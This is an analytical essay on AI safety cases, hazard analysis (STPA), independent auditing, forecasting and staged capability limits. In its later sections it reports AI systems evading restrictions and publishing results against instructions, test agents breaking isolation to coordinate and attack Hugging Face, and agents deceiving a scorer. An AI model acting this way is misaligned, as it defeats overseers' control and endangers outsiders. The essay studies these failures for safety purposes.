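On 2 September 2006, the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot air pipe. Three design decisions between about 1969 and 1989 had created the danger, and nobody had recognised it.

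BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet with the Ministry of Defence's project team between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave considered this the best opportunity to find the flaw, and called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

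Leveson's explanation, bias, fits this case well. The conclusion came first, and 30 years of flying looked like strong evidence for it even though nobody had checked what was next to the hot pipe. But bias wasn't the only problem. A company that leaves its analysis of most hazards unfinished and keeps quiet about it would probably do any other kind of analysis badly too. The project also nominally had an outside examiner, but he didn't examine anything.

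Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. He suggested making them much shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors what they were looking for. According to Feakins and colleagues, industry authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, but Clymer and colleagues have since proposed that frontier AI developers have a risk case reviewed alongside the safety case.

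### The submarine programme that Leveson prefers

Leveson's counter-example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy set it up in 1963 after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a test dive with 129 people on board, probably because a pipe joint failed and let in seawater. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

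SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of the hull and getting back to the surface if water comes in. For these it prescribes detailed requirements for design, materials, manufacture and testing. The Navy certifies a submarine only if there is "objective quality evidence" that it meets them. This evidence must consist of facts that someone else can verify, such as a measurement of a particular weld, rather than an engineer's opinion that the weld is probably fine.

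The Navy also divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, a separate technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety and quality organisation checks compliance. A programme manager can choose among options the technical authority has approved, but cannot waive a requirement because the submarine is late. Auditors examine each submarine before certification. They also examine the shipyards and other organisations that do the work.

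At the old rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 20 more submarines by now. Some of the improvement must have come from better submarines and training, though, since many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Engineers in 1963 also understood flooding well enough to specify what a sound hull requires, an advantage AI developers lack. Nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for a language model that never helps with an attack. SUBSAFE's separation of authority is easier to copy, because an AI company could give someone outside the product team the final decision on a safety requirement without knowing exactly how its model works.

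### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

For systems too new to have a rulebook like SUBSAFE's, Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Many older methods start from a component and ask what happens if it breaks. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, because an accident can happen when every component does exactly what its designers specified, as on the Airbus at Warsaw. Leveson and John Thomas set out the method in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). It has four steps:

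1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts ask of every action whether it could cause a hazard if the controller omits it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
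4. Work out the scenarios in which each unsafe action could happen.

Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He started from a published sketch of a safety case by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, in which an AI company uses its own agent for internal work and must stop it from sending out sensitive information. A short analysis of such a company, with invented details, might go as follows.

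The loss is that confidential data reach an outsider. The hazard is that the agent can send data out of the company when nobody can stop it. In the control structure, the agent acts on the company's computers, and a second AI model monitors its actions and can suspend it. An employee on call reviews the monitor's alerts and can end the suspension. Managers decide how sensitive the monitor is and how many people review alerts.

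One of the control actions is "suspend the agent". It is unsafe for the monitor to leave the agent running while the agent sends out data, or to suspend it only after the data have gone. It may also be unsafe to suspend the agent halfway through repairing a security flaw. If the employee ends a suspension before anyone has investigated, the agent can resume what it was doing.

The analysts then ask why an employee would do that. She may have learned to dismiss alerts quickly because 398 of the day's 400 were false. The alert may show her the agent's last action but not the hour before it. Her manager may have complained about delays. Testing how accurately the monitor detects leaks would reveal none of these problems, because they arise after it has correctly raised the alarm.

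Mylius found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and he recommends using it alongside capability thresholds and tests. His study supports the method only modestly. The system was hypothetical, so nobody could compare the scenarios with what later went wrong. STPA also leaves analysts to decide how much detail the control structure includes, and they can't identify unsafe actions by a controller they have left out.

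Few studies have compared STPA with other methods on AI systems. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) applied both STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component or step could fail, to products built around text-to-image models. Both methods uncovered technical hazards as well as social and ethical ones, which they were not designed to find. Many of these hazards came from interactions among models, users and development teams. Analysts could find them with very little information about the model itself, which is useful for a company that builds on someone else's model.

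*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, by Sulaman and colleagues, compares the hazards that the two methods found in a car's forward collision avoidance system. STPA found more hazards from software errors and slightly more from interactions between components, while FMEA found more component failures. The study covered only one system and did not involve machine learning, but it gives engineers a reason to use both methods and little reason to assume that either finds every hazard.

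Hazard analysis cannot fully replace the safety case. After analysts have listed 60 ways for the agent to cause harm and engineers have dealt with them, somebody still needs reasons to decide whether the company should run the agent, and writing those reasons down is the start of a safety case. Leveson and York therefore disagree less than they seem to, since York's methods also begin with hazards. The practical difference is whether the people who look for hazards are also trying to finish a document meant to show that the system is safe.

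### Ryan Greenblatt's objection

AI companies have a strong reason to finish their safety cases. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, expects that if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably fail to make a rigorous case that the risk of catastrophe is very low, and will probably continue development anyway.

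Feakins and colleagues report his further complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's beliefs less accurate. This could happen if a company has promised a safety case and has already decided to release the model, because its staff are then under pressure to write a weak argument in confident language. An employee with doubts has to challenge a document that the launch depends on. If the company had only promised to publish its evidence of risk, the same employee could improve the report by writing that nobody knows whether the monitor works.

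A report of evidence can also mislead, because someone chooses what goes into it. A missing step may also be harder to notice in 40 separate test results than in an explicit argument. But Greenblatt is right about the incentive, and better diagrams don't remove it.

In a related criticism, Bowen and colleagues read the British military standard as requiring evaluators only to confirm one compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man because the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until a system leaves service. They concede that some of the safety cases proposed for frontier AI may have given Bowen and colleagues this impression.

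### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

No one has shown whether safety cases reduce accidents. The most detailed review is *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), which David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill wrote for NASA about assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. They surveyed more than 50 publications and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, then grouped the claimed benefits into seven main ones and gave the evidence for and against each. Most of this evidence is experience and expert opinion, which can show that engineers find safety cases helpful for organising their thoughts but not how many accidents would have happened without them.

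Better evidence would be hard to get, because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry averages one major accident every 10 years, and safety cases would cut this to one every 20 years. In the 20 years after their introduction, the expected number of accidents would be one instead of two. But even if safety cases had no effect, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no more than one accident in that time, so a regulator could easily mistake good luck for a successful policy. Safety cases also tend to come after a disaster, along with new equipment, new managers and more inspectors, which makes it hard to tell which change made the difference.

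Researchers could instead test the parts of the method. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested one part in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), which reviewed techniques for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. Proponents had usually supported their techniques with an example that gave a plausible answer. Leveson warns against this practice of looking for cases in which a method works. Graydon and Holloway showed that the same techniques could also give implausible answers, and they recommended more validation before anyone relied on such numbers to approve a critical system.

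The alternatives also lack firm evidence. SUBSAFE has a good record, but only in one organisation, and studies of STPA mostly count hazards that analysts found on paper.

### Assurance 2.0 and the reply from York

Bloomfield and Rushby, who would rather rely on checks around an AI than on the AI itself, have tried to make the search for problems part of the safety case. In their approach, Assurance 2.0, the people writing the case must record each doubt, called a defeater, as they think of it, attach it to the claim it threatens, and then answer it. They can answer with new evidence or a change to the design, or accept the doubt and explain why it is small enough. Answered defeaters stay in the record, so a reviewer can see what the writers considered and look for what they missed.

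Bloomfield and Rushby set a demanding standard, which they call indefeasibility, for when to stop looking for doubts. The people making a safety argument should have looked so thoroughly that they can think of no credible new information that would overturn their conclusion. For instance, they could not claim that the X-ray tool was safe while it was still unclear how carefully radiologists read unflagged images.

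Assurance 2.0 also recommends weighing evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a safe system would pass a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one would pass it 90% of the time. A reviewer who was 50% confident that the system was safe should be only 51% confident after it passes. If an unsafe system would pass just 5% of the time, the same result should raise the reviewer's confidence to 95%. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weak evidence of safety, like the first test. A fire could start only if fuel reached the hot pipe, so even an aircraft with the flaw was likely to fly for many years without a fire.

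Recording defeaters is a good answer to careless optimism. It works less well against authors who want a particular result, because they also choose the defeaters. They could record ten easily answered doubts and leave out the one that would delay the launch. Companies would do better to have the defeaters written by someone else, preferably someone whose job does not depend on the release.

Habli and colleagues at York, by contrast, regard the way of thinking behind a safety case as its greatest strength. They accept that without it the work can become a bureaucratic exercise, as it did with the Nimrod. On this view, the Nimrod's safety case was bad because the people who made it worked badly. Safety engineers had recognised the danger themselves, and in 2008 Kelly complained about "safety case shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens after approval.

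The reply is fair to the Nimrod review, which blamed leadership and culture as much as engineering. It also explains why Feakins and colleagues object when Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about organisational culture matter only for AI systems of low capability. An organisation with a very capable model needs a good culture more, because its mistakes could be worse. But York's reply makes the method hard to test. If people credit safety cases with every good outcome and blame every bad one on misuse, no accident could show that the method was at fault. A method that works only when people have the right attitude also needs a way to check whether they have it, and they are poor judges of that themselves.

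### Who examines the developers

Critics and defenders mostly agree that someone who did not build the system should examine it. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its models. After leaving the company, he argued in *The Atlantic* that its culture was "broken" and that it moved from one launch to the next without the necessary care. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises his comparison with nuclear plants and busy airports, which have layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning so that one person's error does not cause a disaster. Robinson thinks AI companies have much less of this, although a major loss of control could do more harm than a meltdown.

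His comparison is mainly about how carefully companies work, but American nuclear plants are also inspected in a useful way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appoints inspectors who work at each plant every day, and it recovers most of its budget through fees from the industry. The operator pays for the inspection but cannot choose the inspector or dismiss one who finds too many problems, so who pays the inspector matters less than who can replace her.

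The companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 will choose their own auditors. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by the end of January 2027. The accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor that the company hires, and presumably pays, may do excellent work, but it has an interest in being hired again.

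Anthropic has separately promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). This should help evaluators find problems while they are still easy to fix, which a single audit before release may not do. However, the commitment is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw the access.

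Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and investment firms. The industry funds that regulator, but a government agency supervises it. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, SAFA would have no government oversight, so it would lack the most important safeguard in the original.

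*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article by 李 for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest public account of the plan. SAFA would support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Accreditation could be valuable because almost anyone can now claim to audit a frontier model. A working group is considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, so the founding companies have a large say in who runs SAFA. The group has not decided how membership will work or whether SAFA will test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the standards could keep competitors out.

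Illinois has an AI audit law, SB 315, and campaigners want a national requirement. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued that audits must be both mandatory and independent (ARI, 2026). A mandatory audit may not be independent, because the law can still let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

Congress has several proposals before it. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would prevent the release of covered models until an independent audit confirmed that they met the applicable standards (Crowell & Moring, *Proposed AI Governance Framework*, 2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include third-party audits (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has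 since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws. Her version would also require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

Other proposals would have the government do the analysis. Under the American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, developers would have to let the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and that release would generally depend on the developer following its recommendations. A developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model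 through. The NSA would not share the developer's commercial interests, but it would review a finished model, too late to influence most of the design.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal with no legal force, calls for federal examiners to review safeguards while models are being built. Teams of examiners would work inside the companies with full access to facilities and models. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would set the safeguards required at each level. The proposal leaves open who would pay for the examiners, but it is based on bank supervision and nuclear inspection, where the industry bears much of the cost.

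Of these arrangements, it comes closest to SUBSAFE, with government requirements and examiners whom the developer does not choose. It would also need many skilled people. According to ETV Bharat, industry insiders already worry that the federal centre that tests AI models lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex ones. The examiners would mainly check whether a model's safeguards match its hazard level. Leveson would want them to have time to look for hazards that are not on the scale, because otherwise they could approve a system whose real danger nobody has listed.

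## Whether the effects of AI can be foreseen, and what to do if they cannot

Every method described so far works only on dangers that somebody has identified. York's engineers write safety requirements for the hazards they have found. The designer of a guard decides what it should block, and a developer making an inability argument lists the ways its model could cause harm. Even STPA, which is designed to find hazards, covers only the controllers that analysts include in their diagram. This is enough for a hazard like a sudden change in a drug dose, which any intensive care doctor would think of. But careful people have often failed to foresee what an AI system would do, or what others would do with it.

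### Why the effects are hard to foresee

A developer can measure how much a language model has improved without knowing what it has become able to do. In initial training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. A standard measure of its success is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

N is the number of tokens in a text the model has not seen, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower result is better.

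Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 40%. Yet GPT-4 could usefully work through problems in written steps, which led to today's reasoning models. OpenAI saw transformative abilities appear in cybersecurity and mathematics at log-perplexities below 0.8, which on the same assumption means a probability above about 45%.

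Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was not obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at those values. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A hazard analyst would have a similar problem if told that a plant will soon handle a new chemical, but not which one.

AI abilities can also arrive later than predicted. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. A hospital that had taken his advice would now be short of the radiologists that the safety case for its X-ray tool depends on.

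People use AI systems in ways the developers did not plan. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview of a conversational model. Within months, lawyers in New York, one of whom thought it was a kind of search engine, had asked it for precedents and filed a brief that cited court decisions it had invented. In June 2023 the judge in the case, *Mata v. Avianca*, imposed a $5,000 fine. OpenAI knew that the model made false statements, but a false statement in a court filing is a different hazard from one in casual conversation.

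People also change how they work once a system is in place. Doctors at four Polish centres began using AI that points out adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI before and after it was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the doctors lost some skill, no test of the AI could have revealed it, because the harm occurs when the AI is off.

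Systems that each work as intended can produce absurd results when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon offering a textbook about flies for millions of dollars. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's set its price at about 1.27 times the first's, so each round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, and the real price peaked above that. The pricing rules were simple and involved no learning. Either rule was harmless with a human competitor, so an engineer who examined one of them alone would have found nothing wrong.

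Some harms to society build up so slowly that there is never an accident to investigate or an incident to report. Programmers used to post many of their questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where others could later find the answers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, whose questions it was less able to answer. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get a quicker answer and has no reason to complain, but people who would have found the public answer years later will not have it. Whether they lose more than today's programmers gain is debatable.

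### The forecasting record

Experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI models improve on tests, which makes it harder for analysts to prepare for the right abilities at the right time. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel of experts to predict scores for 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Their median forecast was 14%. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems, more than twice the forecast, although the sets vary, so a single result is only a rough guide.

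Scores can also rise too fast for anyone to plan around them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, in early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A safety case written in March might reasonably have assumed that models cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings, but that assumption would have needed a new justification by September.

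Outside tests, the effects have sometimes been smaller than such scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Those with access to AI models did not do significantly better than those without. The result is reassuring about mid-2025 models, but a trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, and it provides little evidence about later models.

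Software shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, and AI apparently sped up those steps much less.

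A test score depends mostly on the model, while an effect on the world usually also depends on people changing what they do. Hazards may follow the same pattern. Those that require only ability, such as an agent breaking into a computer system, could arrive sooner than experts expect, while those that require millions of people to adopt a product could arrive later. Four results are far too few to establish this pattern, but they show why a developer should not plan its safeguards around the median forecast. Even if forecasters are perfectly calibrated, an ability will arrive before the median date half the time.

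### Two failures that testing missed

In 2026 OpenAI twice discovered dangerous behaviour that its tests had not led it to expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI observed failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent about an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and published them on a public website instead.

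Earlier models had given up when they met such a restriction. The company's assurance had in effect relied on the next model doing the same, so nobody had established whether the restriction would hold against a model that kept trying. In other cases, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The safeguards were designed on the assumption that checking each action separately was enough.

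OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the failures it knew about, but much weaker evidence about failures it had not yet seen.

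When OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a larger failure had already occurred. Earlier that month, the company had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of cyber skills, intending to keep each one isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

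The assumption that the agents would stay isolated was wrong, and the number of agents made the error matter more. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a way to contact the others, a tester who watched 100 agents would almost certainly conclude that they stay isolated. But with 20,000 agents, there is an 86% chance that at least one finds the way, and it can then tell the rest. Tests of a single agent could not have shown that the agents would together reach milestones none could have reached alone, or that some would risk failing their own task to get information for the group.

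The testers had also assumed that every task was possible, but some were not, and the agents that first looked for ways to cheat were mostly those given impossible tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Many agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put great effort into deceiving it, although OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. To foresee the attack, an analyst would have had to predict both the testers' mistake and the agents' false belief.

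The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it beyond free use of its models. Their account has gaps because the data did not include all the agents' activity, and there was so much data that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it made no undisclosed redactions that were important to their conclusions. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. This person's job was to investigate how AI models misbehave, so the surprise suggests that more expertise alone would not have led anyone to list the hazard.

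### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples is the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A government acting on this forecast would have tarred the roads, which would not have addressed congestion, exhaust fumes or the growth of suburbs where people need a car.

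The X-ray tool could follow the same course. In its first month, the hospital can switch it off without much trouble. Five years later, the hospital may have more patients and fewer radiologists at night, and young doctors may never have worked through an unsorted queue. If a study then shows that radiologists miss things in unflagged images, the hospital will have no quick way to go back to working without the tool.

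Unlike carmakers, AI developers can sometimes withdraw their products overnight. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, which makes the second half of the dilemma less severe. But it cannot withdraw what the model has already released. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results, which described a faster way to train small language models, the company quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public competition cite it, including one submitted by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The information was useful and harmless, but instructions for a weapon would have been just as hard to withdraw.

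Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, and so to prefer options they could monitor and correct easily, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Winther and Fredriksen's plant with an AI controller fits this advice because the old control system stays in place. The hospital could follow it by having its radiologists read one day's images each week without the tool. This takes time, and managers who see no sign of a problem will be tempted to end the practice.

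### Precaution and pausing

People can learn from their mistakes only if they can recover from the first serious one. That is the best reason to stop building more capable systems until someone can show that they are safe. A nuclear operator makes the safety case before starting the reactor. On this view, a developer should likewise be allowed to train its next model only if it can say what the model will be able to do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Stricter proposals include an indefinite limit on the computation used to train any one model, and an agreement led by the United States and China, with inspectors tracking AI chips to verify compliance. A limit on computation has the advantage that nobody needs to identify the hazards beforehand.

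Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That reason no longer applies, because he considers current models extremely valuable for this research. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

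Amodei still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, and he asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely. This second criticism matters more here, because an assurance argument is supposed to establish whether AI can be built safely.

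The harm caused by delay is a serious objection even to a pause that everyone observes. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a long halt to AI research could lead to many more such deaths. The ALARP test does not settle whether to pause, because it requires an estimate of the risk, and advocates of a pause base their case on the claim that nobody can make that estimate.

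Short pauses for a specific purpose are easier to defend. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards.

### Limits in stages

Amodei instead proposes slowing AI development without stopping it. He considers this urgent because AI has begun to help build its successors, which speeds up progress, and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a large group of agents can misbehave. That attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group with greater abilities could take over a large number of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars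 in damage. This is one person's forecast, and the record of such forecasts gives some reason for caution about either accepting or dismissing it.

His September essay proposes three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the employee-level access that Anthropic has promised. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The November essay turns some of this into principles for legislation, including a speed limit meant to stop AI from improving itself without restraint.

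OpenAI had also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and on 30 November 2026 it proposed a way to start. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could move as safeguards improved. According to InfoCom, they would limit even a perfectly aligned system because people could lose control of it if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

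For the first threshold, developers would agree on a level of capability, measured by perplexity and other evaluations, and commit not to pass it until they could monitor a model's behaviour reliably enough. Pachocki, who set out the technical idea a week earlier, suggests that one milestone could be a successor to today's monitors, which depend on reading a model's written reasoning.

This addresses the problem of unknown abilities better than a list of hazards does. The number alone triggers the review, so nobody needs to know what a model at 0.68 will be able to do. Similarly, test pilots take a new aircraft to higher speeds in steps and examine the data before each increase, so they do not need to know in advance which part will start to vibrate.

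The comparison depends on having something like an airspeed indicator. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later training and from models learning to reason in steps. A limit based on perplexity alone would not have triggered a review of any of that progress, so OpenAI's proposal would have to rely heavily on its "other evaluations". Those evaluations test for abilities that somebody has thought of, which brings back the original difficulty of foreseeing AI's effects.

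Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's own list of weaknesses. Developers use different texts to measure perplexity, so their figures are hard to compare. Text also cannot be predicted perfectly, so there is a floor to how low a model's figure can go, and nobody knows where that floor is. If a model improves from 0.70 to 0.68, it has closed one fifteenth of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.40, but one fifth if the floor is 0.60. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability. Later stages could therefore be more dangerous than earlier ones, even if the measured improvement is the same.

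Enforcement is just as uncertain. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what governments would do. InfoCom also says outsiders cannot verify the published figures because they come from the company's internal code. Mowshowitz thinks a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks without taking it seriously. He adds that the companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have not given them all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

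Governments may not want limits either. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that whoever wins at AI wins, and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Staged limits would become a pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models become more aware of being evaluated, and thinks a burst of progress in initial training could come as soon as 2027. Anews quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. That commitment would matter most, and be hardest to keep, if they reached the limit with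 no reliable monitor available and a competitor unwilling to wait.

### Release in small steps

Many developers would rather release a model to a few people, watch what happens and then decide whether to release it more widely. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, since test conditions never perfectly match real use. Its long-running model is a good example of this approach. Only a limited number of people had access, so OpenAI could notice the problems and withdraw the model before the public could use it. The incidents also gave the company material for better tests. Improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use, which developers can rarely say of tests that aren't based on real incidents.

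The approach also handles unplanned uses well. If OpenAI had first given ChatGPT to a few hundred professionals, it might have learned that some lawyers would use the chatbot as a search engine before any of them relied on it in a brief. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes widening the company's tests as models gain abilities and people find new uses. It also says that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

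Mowshowitz thinks this warning should go much further. He argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI progress has already had several sudden jumps and that many current trends in how models behave would reverse in sufficiently capable systems. A model that obeys its overseers only because it could not get away with disobeying might look just as reliable at every early stage as one that will keep obeying. If he is right, experience with weak models could make people overconfident about strong ones.

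Expanding access in small steps also doesn't ensure that ability grows in small steps. A company can train a far more capable model and still describe its release to ten customers as cautious. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so even this usual first step can endanger outsiders. Developers who rely on this approach need to treat training and testing as steps too, each with its own limits on what the model can reach.

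Slow harms are harder to catch this way. Comparing the Polish doctors' detection rates was useful only after they had worked with AI for months, and activity on Stack Overflow took half a year to fall by 25%. When a developer replaces its model every few weeks, no release lasts long enough for anyone to observe such an effect. A hospital could allow for this by deciding in advance how long each stage should last and what result would stop the rollout, and by continuing to monitor the tool after full adoption.

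### Building resilience

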